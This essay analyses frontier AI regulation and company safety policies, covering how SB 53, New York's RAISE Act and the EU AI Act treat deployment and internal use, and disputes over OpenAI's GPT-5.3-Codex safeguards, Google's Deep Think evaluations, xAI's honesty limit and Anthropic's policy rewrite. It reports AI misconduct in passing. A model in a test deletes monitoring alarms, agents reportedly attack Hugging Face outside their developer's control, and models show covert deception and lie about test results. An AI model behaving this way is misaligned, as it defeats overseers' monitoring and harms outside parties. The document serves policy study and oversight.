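SB 53 settles most of what the Seoul text leaves open. In AGORA's copy, deploying means to "make a frontier model available to a third party" who can then use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's act sets the same timing.

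The definition doesn't require a release to be public, finished or large, so releasing a model to a single customer counts as deployment. Suppose the fictional Larkfield gives outsiders access to its newest model in one of four ways.

| Larkfield's release | The purpose it gives | Deployment under SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A research preview, free to two million people | Collecting feedback | Almost certainly, because most people will simply be using the model |
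| A paid preview for software developers | Early access for customers | Yes |
| Access for 40 partner companies, which use the model to find flaws in their own software | Defence against hackers | Yes, unless the partners are mainly testing the model |
| Access for an outside red team | Finding dangerous behaviour | No |

The last row shows why the exclusion exists. Without the exclusion, Larkfield would have to publish its risk assessment before the red team could help with it.

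The doubtful cases depend on the meaning of "primary purpose". Grammatically, the phrase refers to the purpose of giving access, so the company's motive seems to matter more than what users do with the model. A company could therefore argue that it gave access mainly to evaluate the model, and Doshi's account of experimental releases comes close to this argument. It would probably fail for a release like Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a company that says it wants its best model in more people's hands is describing use as its purpose. A court would have more trouble with a developer that gave 100,000 volunteers free access, surveyed each of them every week and used the answers to train the next version. The survey would be real evaluation, but the volunteers would also have a powerful model to use as they liked.

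The act doesn't define "third party" either. It defines "affiliate", but uses that term only to add up revenue. It is therefore unclear whether a developer deploys a model by giving it to its parent company or a subsidiary. This could matter when one group owns both an AI laboratory and a large consumer business.

SB 53 was not yet law when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it had been in force and the model had exceeded the act's compute threshold, Google's card would have been 22 days late. Google would also have had to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which the April card left out. The summary would not have had to name anyone, so the parliamentarians' third demand goes further than SB 53.

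### What users learn from "preview"

For customers, the "preview" label mostly concerns how long they can rely on a model. In *Deprecations*, its schedule for retiring models, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants. It may withdraw a preview on "much shorter notice, such as 2 weeks", and it advises customers not to build critical business systems on one unless they can switch quickly. This warning is useful, but it contains no information about which tests OpenAI has run, which safeguards are in place or how many people have access.

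The "preview" label doesn't even reliably indicate how long a model will stay available. OpenAI gave three months' notice before it withdrew o1-preview and GPT-4.5, both sold as previews. But the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo stayed on sale until 26 March 2026, about 26 months, so a business could sensibly have built on it. OpenAI plans to retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which never carried the label, after 16 months. If a company's pledge applied only to finished products, and the company treated previews as unfinished, the pledge could fail to cover a model for most of the time that people used it.

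### Staged release as a safety practice

Companies can reasonably defend previews on the grounds that releasing a model in stages is safer than giving it to everybody at once. The developer can find and fix problems while few people have access, and withdraw the model if it can't fix them.

A little arithmetic shows both the strength of this defence and its limits. If a fault appears in a share *r* of conversations, the chance that *n* conversations contain no example of it is

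*(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)*

If a fault appears in a fraction *r* of conversations, a developer needs about 3/*r* conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000, which fifty testers could produce with sixty conversations each. One that appears once in ten million takes about 30 million. Red teams do better than this because they search for faults deliberately, but they can still miss the ones nobody thinks to look for. Some rare problems will therefore appear only in wide use, so a company has some basis for calling a wide preview a form of testing.

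But 30 million conversations are a public release in any ordinary sense, and by then about three members of the public will have encountered the fault. The argument for learning from wide use is also a reason to tell those people what the developer already knows, and it doesn't justify delaying the report.

Staging reduces risk if the early groups are small and the developer reviews what they found before widening access. Google went from its first release to all of its free users in nine days at most, which left little time for such a review. Anthropic was more cautious in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it first offered only to selected users. A restricted preview can evidently come with a long report. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, cites page 203 of the preview's system card, and that card came out before the first release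 of a Mythos-class model to the general public, which Fortune dates to 9 June 2026.

If even a small trial required a 200-page card, some developers would skip the trial and go straight to a full launch, which would be worse. A model can also change during a preview, so an early report may describe a version nobody uses any more. A short, dated summary of the tests already run would meet both concerns, and Google says it had run those tests by 25 March.

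### Models at work inside the company

The developer's own staff are the first to use many models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It argues that the most advanced systems will be used internally first, mainly for economic reasons. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that does part of their work speeds up the development of its successor, which can do more of it, so the leading company pulls further ahead. That company may then prefer to keep its best model to itself, because selling access would help its rivals catch up.

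Much of Stix and colleagues' evidence consisted of forecasts by company leaders. Pistillo has since collected firmer evidence of internal use before release from the developers' own system cards. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff provisional versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, and reported that it had used Opus 4.7 "substantially internally before deploying it". OpenAI's staff also appear to have used GPT-5.5 before its release. These cases show that companies use their best models before releasing them, but not that they will keep such models to themselves, since all four went on sale and a developer with large computing bills has good reason to sell.

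Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4.7 also defines deployment as starting when people outside the company get the model, after staff have used it for months. Meta's safety framework, by contrast, has a category of "internal deployment" for models that only Meta's personnel can use. A promise to do something "before deployment" would therefore fall due at different times at the two companies, and an outsider who compared only the wording of the promises would miss the difference.

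The difference matters because a model inside a company often has fewer restraints and more power than the version on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which researchers use because refusals interfere with their work. Internal systems may also read private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, and some staff can rewrite the instructions that govern them. But the users are employees whom the company knows and can dismiss, so the danger from malicious strangers is much smaller. The remaining dangers are a disloyal employee, theft, and a model that acts in ways its developer didn't intend. In 2026, models that OpenAI was still evaluating harmed outsiders, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable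 Relief*.

The Seoul commitments cover some internal use, even if "deploy" means only release to outsiders. Signatories promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle" and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy models above their risk thresholds. A company has already developed any model of its own that its staff are using, so the last-resort promise can apply to that model. Promises that depend on deployment alone, including many if-then rules in safety frameworks, are easier to read as not covering internal use.

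### Whether the law covers internal use

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and Europe and found that "deploy" in most of them could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper compared four regimes more closely and were less reassured: the EU's AI Act, with the Code of Practice that spells out duties for developers of general-purpose models; SB 53; New York's RAISE Act; and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

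| Regime | Does it cover internal use? | When must the developer look again? | What do officials get? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, but no court has tested it | When the developer judges that something material has changed | The safety framework; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes for risk management, no for public reports | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summaries |
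| RAISE Act | As in SB 53, for models with a link to New York | Every three months | Confidential summaries and a register of developers |
| AIREA (proposed) | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment doesn't apply | Once a year, when officials update their plan for Congress | Code, data and weights, on request |

The EU AI Act arguably covers internal use. It applies to systems that a provider puts into service, which it defines to include supply "for own use", so an agent that a developer builds for its own engineers seems to qualify. The underlying model is harder to bring in, because the Act's scope clause mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Kwon and Casper rely on Recital 97, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.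 The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Since a recital guides interpretation and can't create a duty by itself, the argument is plausible but not secure.

The Act also excludes systems and models that a provider builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company could describe nearly all of its internal work as research, but Kwon and Casper think the exemption is narrower than that. They would apply it to a model built to study deception, for example, but not to one that helps design the next commercial product, because research is then no longer the "sole" purpose. Another clause excludes testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service,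 which they read as ending once the company puts the system to work. Both readings seem right to me as a matter of plain language, but Kwon and Casper take much of their European analysis from Pistillo, so the two papers aren't independent support. Pistillo concludes that coverage "remains an open question".

Both state laws explicitly cover internal use. They define "deploy" by third-party access, so the public report doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper object that neither law defines "extensively". Larkfield could measure it by the share of staff who use the model, the hours it runs, or the importance of its work, and choose whichever gave the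 lowest figure. An agent that can start training runs might never count as extensively used if only three engineers use it.

The objection is sound but affects less of SB 53 than Kwon and Casper imply, because "extensively" appears only in the clause about reviewing safeguards. The clauses on managing risk and on sending summaries to the state refer to "internal use" without a qualifier. The word "any" may be a weaker spot. A developer has to send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it has little to send if its framework calls for few assessments.

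Incident reports also provide information about internal models, since SB 53 requires them whether or not the developer has deployed the model, but the threshold is high. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers during a test and did modest damage might fit none of these categories. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

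New York also requires large developers to register every two years, so officials at least know whom to ask. Its act has a geographic limit, which law firms describe differently. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the final text as covering models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary refers to developers who make their models available there, which would leave out a model used only internally. The wording that Wiley quotes is the better guide, but a developer whose staff and computers for internal models are outside the state could avoid the act under either wording.

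The federal bill would give officials the widest powers, including the power to demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but it may have the least reach in practice. Officials would have to know that a developer had a covered model before demanding these, and a model used only internally gives few outward signs of its existence. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deploying without compliance, applies only when a model leaves "the custody of the developer".

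### Reports on systems that keep changing

A model on sale usually has a version number, partly because customers' software breaks if the model changes without warning. An internal model has no such customers, so engineers can retrain it on the company's code, connect it to new tools and split it into variants from one week to the next. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies daily. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to matter.

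Suppose Larkfield treats a 5% improvement on its internal tests as material, and its model improves by 0.5% a day. Each daily change is well below the limit, but after 90 days the model has improved by 57% (1.005⁹⁰ ≈ 1.57). Larkfield could avoid this problem by comparing each version with the last one it assessed, which would require a new assessment on the tenth day. Neither state law requires that comparison, and both let the developer decide when a modification is substantial.

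The European Code comes closer because it calls for assessment throughout a model's life and treats new tools or more computing power at run time as possible reasons to update a report. But the developer still judges whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. Quarterly summaries arrive regardless of what the developer thinks of the changes, but they can be up to three months late and don't include the underlying test data.

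Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would cover Larkfield's three engineers and their agent, but officials would have to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model before assessment would be easier to check, though it would include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Either rule would also burden ordinary research if legislators defined it too broadly. The more detail developers have to disclose, the more a leak could help competitors or thieves.

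Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to manage that last drawback by sorting the information first. They propose disclosures about an internal model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and weigh the benefits and risks of each. Developers could publish some of this information in system cards and put the rest in the confidential reports that the state laws and the European Code already require. A developer could start doing this voluntarily, without first settling whether its own staff's use of a model counts as deployment.

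## How companies read the conditions that trigger safeguards

Even when a company accepts that a model is in scope and that it has deployed the model, its safety framework may not require extra safeguards. Most frameworks require the expensive ones only if a further condition is met, usually a finding about what the model can do. The fictional company Larkfield avoided meeting its condition by announcing that its cyberattack threshold applied only to models that can also work alone for days, an ability it couldn't yet measure. OpenAI made a very similar argument about a real model in February 2026.

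### GPT-5.3-Codex and an added condition

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the coding model as the first that the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could not rule it out and chose to be cautious. In the most realistic test, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once on 80% of 15 simulated networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

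The classification triggered several duties. A table in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework matches the risks at each capability level with safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, one entry requires safeguards "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These must meet the High standard, which Appendix C.2 illustrates. Unlike misuse safeguards, which target malicious users, they are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative.

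The phrase that caused the dispute is in the column of risks, where OpenAI warns that, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Long-range autonomy means carrying out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

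OpenAI put misuse safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex but did not claim to have met the misalignment standard for internal use. Near the end of the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model needed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

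The two readings differ by one condition:

*Critics: High cyber capability AND large-scale internal use → misalignment safeguards*

*OpenAI: High cyber capability AND large-scale internal use AND long-range autonomy → misalignment safeguards*

The table gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The column heading is "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard should address a risk in the neighbouring cell, and the only risk there that comes from a misaligned model involves long-range autonomy. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to work out how a harm could plausibly happen before choosing safeguards. This particular harm seems unlikely if a model can't act alone for long.

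But the drafters put other limits directly into the safeguards column, where misuse safeguards are "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards are "for large-scale internal deployment". If they had also wanted to limit the duty to autonomous models, that column was the obvious place to do it.

Appendix C.2 is a bigger problem for OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that the company can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". The suggested evidence for that claim is that the model fails long-range autonomy tests. This makes sense on the critics' reading, because OpenAI can satisfy the duty by proving that the model lacks autonomy. But OpenAI reads the duty as applying only to models that have long-range autonomy, so the company could never use the claim to satisfy it.

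OpenAI's reading also fits poorly with a second table in the framework. In that table's row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a misalignment report for models with High capability in any of its main risk categories. If the row applies only to autonomous models, it already covers an autonomous model with High cybersecurity capability, and the separate cybersecurity entry adds little. If it applies to every High model, GPT-5.3-Codex needed a report whether or not it was autonomous. OpenAI could answer that the row lists only "potential" responses and that the cybersecurity entry sets a standard as well as requiring paperwork. That makes the overlap less of a problem for OpenAI's reading, but the critics' reading still fits the document as a whole better.

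There is also a little evidence of how people understood the text before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary from April 2025, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, without mentioning autonomy. But it adds "probably", so even a careful early reader had some doubt.

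### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

The practical difference between the readings depends on how much anyone knows about a model's autonomy.

| Evidence on long-range autonomy | Critics' reading | OpenAI's reading, as it applied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has it | OpenAI needs oversight, restricted permissions or another safeguard | The same |
| Nobody can tell | The same | No misalignment safeguards needed |
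| The model lacks it | OpenAI needs a report that demonstrates the lack | No misalignment safeguards needed |

When the evidence is clear, the readings differ at most in whether they require a report. They differ more when nobody can tell whether a model meets the condition, as was arguably the case with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks.

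The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI thought the model's results in the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the challenges set by the security company Irregular, which require planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it. The company may well have been right that GPT-5.3-Codex did not meet it.

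OpenAI treated the two uncertain capabilities differently. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it did not "yet have evidence" of it. If OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out autonomy, its own reading of the conditions might have required the misalignment safeguards too.

If the safeguards had been triggered, OpenAI would have needed to do more. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the system reviewed actions only after the model had taken them. The company conceded that this would not be adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. It still thought the monitoring suggested that the models had a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo Research found low but non-zero rates of covert deception.

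One test result shows why monitoring after the fact may not be enough. In a simulated network, alarms locked GPT-5.3-Codex out just as it reached its target. It found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alarms, deleted the alarms and finished the task. OpenAI had told it to attack the network, so this was not misalignment, but disabling a monitoring system is one of the skills the framework's risk column describes.

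### The complaint under California's law

The Midas Project, Gallagher's group, argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy, because SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the group argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The group added that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

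OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed about the wording and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". According to Gallagher, the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion as Calvin.

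OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that has the final say under the company's framework when it is unclear whether a model is covered. The framework does not appoint anyone, inside or outside the company, to settle what a safeguard means. Leadership can also decide without the committee. The committee's agreement is therefore useful evidence about the model's abilities, but rather weak evidence about what the public was entitled to expect from the text.

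The timing also counts against OpenAI. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition openly before the launch. Critics might still have called that a weakening, but nobody could have accused the company of departing from the text in force. Instead, OpenAI explained its intended meaning in the card for the model whose release depended on that interpretation. The law's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements may protect what OpenAI said about its compliance. The exemption would be less help if a court found that a company had failed to follow its framework.

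No court appears to have decided the question. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation into a later event, the July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. The state sued over that attack in November under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. In the complaint, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

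Those agents ran on experimental models, not GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack isn't evidence that OpenAI misjudged the earlier model. But it shows that the disputed sentence concerned a real and near-term danger, that a model skilled at hacking would escape its sandbox inside the company.

OpenAI's later behaviour was more cautious. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that in August the company paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. By this account, Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. This raises a similar question of interpretation. The April 2025 framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the reported pause covered only some work. Whether the pause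 fell short depends on which version of the framework was in force and on whether Astra had reached the Critical level or, as Constantin reported, only come near it.

### Deep Think as an update to Gemini 3

Google's case concerns a condition that, when met, requires new tests. On 12 February 2026, a week after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its error rate was more than three quarters lower.

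According to Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. On about 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

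Some parts of this story are firmer than others.

| Claim | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Deep Think scored 84.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 31.1% | Benchmark scores |
| Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro | Google's statement |
| Google ran additional safety evaluations | Google's statement |
| Deep Think ran on what became Gemini 3.1 Pro | The Midas Project's inference, mainly from the timing |
| For a week, people used a new frontier model that Google had not announced | True only if that inference is right |

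The inference is plausible, since a company about to release a stronger model could improve a product built on the old one by switching to the new model. But a reasoning mode can also raise scores substantially without changing the underlying model, by giving it more time or combining several attempts. The comparison also exaggerates the effect of the update, because it is between the new Deep Think and the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro rather than the previous Deep Think. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the mode itself.

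The condition Gallagher quotes concerns an increase in performance, whatever its cause. "It runs on the same model" is therefore a poor answer, though it would be a good one if the promise were about new models rather than stronger updates. Even if Google was right about the underlying model, it still had to explain why such a large gain was not material.

Google could have argued that a higher ARC-AGI-2 score didn't call for new safety tests, since the benchmark doesn't measure knowledge of weapons or skill at hacking, and a framework about severe risks could sensibly reserve new tests for gains that bear on those risks. But general reasoning may bear on all of them, and Google would have to test the updated system to find out. Google says it did run more tests, and if they covered the severe risks in its framework, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. The remaining complaint would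 then be that it pointed the public to older results for a weaker system.

OpenAI's framework handles this problem somewhat better, at least on paper. OpenAI promises to test models at their highest-capability settings, which should include a slow reasoning mode. It also lists incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" as an example of what the framework covers. The word "unexpectedly" is an odd choice, because a company could say it had expected a large improvement that it planned. A broader rule in the same passage would probably still cover such an update, since it applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address.

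### A coding exemption from xAI's honesty limit

xAI's framework used a number as its condition, the 50% limit on lying, which ought to leave less room for interpretation. The first draft, from February 2025, was mostly placeholders. The fuller version, with the limit, arrived in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. The benchmark behind the limit, MASK, uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. It counts a lie only when the model contradicts that belief, so an honest mistake doesn't count.

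At 71.9%, xAI's coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, was almost 22 points over the limit, too far for measurement error to be a likely excuse. By exempting it, xAI added a condition much as OpenAI would six months later:

*Published rule: more than 50% lies on MASK → no deployment*

*Rule as applied: more than 50% lies on MASK AND not a specialised coding model → no deployment*

OpenAI could at least cite a phrase in its own table to support the extra condition. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework applies its limit to all models.

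Exempting the coding model from MASK left it with no limit on dishonesty under this rule. xAI's best defense is that MASK may be the wrong test for this kind of model. People who use a coding assistant rarely press it to lie about matters of fact, and its answers under such pressure may predict little about how it behaves while writing software. But coding models can lie in other ways, such as reporting that a program passed tests it failed or hiding a shortcut from the person who has to approve the work. If xAI thought MASK unsuitable, it could have set a limit on those lies and published the score.

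Secondary accounts of a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, can easily mislead. Gallagher gives it "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold", but the threshold limits *dishonesty*, so the model would be just below it only if it lied 49% of the time. If it was honest 49% of the time, the other 51% could include both lies and evasive answers, and readers could not tell whether it met the limit.

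If 49% is the rate of lying, the model met the limit, though not by enough to settle much. For a test with 1,000 independent questions, the standard error is

*√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016*

or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% range therefore runs from about 46% to 52%, and a second set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the line. A company can also run the test repeatedly during development and stop adjusting the model once it passes. There is nothing dishonest about that if the adjustments make the model more truthful in general, but a score just under a published limit is weak evidence that they did.

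### The pressure to find that a capability is absent

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its binding commitment to pause. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, explained the change by saying the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it might have had to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building.

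A simple calculation shows how this can affect even sincere people. Suppose that declaring a capability present would cost a company $1 billion in delays, and that wrongly declaring it absent would cause $20 billion of harm. If *p* is the probability that the model has the capability, caution is worthwhile for society when

*p × $20 billion > $1 billion*

which means whenever *p* is above 5%. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss from a wrong finding is *p* × $2 billion, and caution pays for the company only when *p* is above 50%. Between 5% and 50%, its financial interest favours finding the capability absent when the public would want the safeguards. Nobody has to lie for this to influence the result. It is enough that staff ask for stronger proof before they accept the expensive answer.

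OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex partly fits this account. The company accepted the High cybersecurity label without proof, which would be unlikely if it were simply giving in to commercial pressure. But it had already spent months preparing the misuse safeguards that the label required. By contrast, it demanded positive evidence of long-range autonomy, a finding that would have required internal safeguards it did not yet have. This pattern could also reflect an honest belief that misuse was the more urgent danger, as OpenAI wrote in the card.

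Karnofsky does not believe that the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He was well placed to judge, and the admission that the pressure existed was unflattering to the company. But the admission also supported the policy change he was defending, and people who work under such pressure may be less likely than others to notice its effect on their judgement.

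## Revised commitments and parallel compliance documents

Anthropic relieved this pressure by rewriting its policy, a different way out of a commitment from those OpenAI and xAI used. When a company revises a promise, the new terms apply only from then on, so an earlier breach is still a breach, and anyone can compare the two texts. If the company instead keeps the words and reinterprets them, the new meaning also applies to what it has already done.

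Revising a commitment can have the same result for a model's users as defining it narrowly. Suppose Larkfield publishes version 3 of its policy on a Monday, without the promise of strict monitoring, and opens Larkfield 4 to its subscribers on Tuesday. It has complied with its current policy, and the model is as unmonitored as if Larkfield had called it a research preview. But the revision gives critics a date and a visible deletion to point to, and possibly a stated reason to dispute.

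Most revisions are more routine than that. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The lapse was trivial and the reason for the change is sensible, but a company could loosen a commitment in the same way after a serious lapse.

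### The pause in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last before the rewrite, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At the time, all of Anthropic's models had to meet ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic had not yet written ASL-4.

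If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a capability threshold, it would treat the model as above it. The model would then need the next level of safeguards, or interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could do neither, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

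Anthropic could get out of its commitments in two ways. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic had set up. Under a footnote, Anthropic also "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace this footnote to a much narrower clause in the 2023 version, which covered only an "extreme emergency" such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the clause in the second version.

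### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved several of its earlier promises to the second category.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or withdraw the model | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
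| Doubt about whether a model has crossed the AI research threshold | Treat it as crossed | The threshold applies once Anthropic determines that the model has crossed it |
| Theft of weights by states | Protection required at the highest AI research threshold | Protection recommended to the industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 security and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable | No threshold at this level |
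| Public account of risk | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, with the company's reasons for going ahead |
| Future safeguards | Standards that were mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are not "hard commitments" |

The second row is important because Anthropic's old rule treated doubt as a reason for caution, and version 3.0 gave that up for its most demanding threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, had required positive evidence of autonomy before it would apply its misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

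The duty to delay survives in an appendix on competitors. Roughly,

*highly capable model AND (clear lead OR all relevant rivals demonstrably safe) AND Anthropic's own safety measures fall short → delay*

"Highly capable" is a high bar, which AI could meet, for example, by doubling the pace of AI progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in the same time. The condition in brackets is even harder to meet. If rivals are close behind and even one of them is careless, or too secretive to assess, neither alternative holds and Anthropic does not have to delay.

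That may well be the situation now. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He describes the appendix as more a signal of intentions than a solution to the coordination problem.

The additions have some substance. Risk Reports also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk, and staff with regular clearance can read the reports unredacted. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. But a full outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", and people at Anthropic or on its governing bodies decide whether each condition is met. In April, version 3.2 improved this a little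 by letting the Trust request reviews and approve the reviewers.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. Such ambiguous evidence was unlikely to do that, especially in a political climate that favoured competitiveness. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone.

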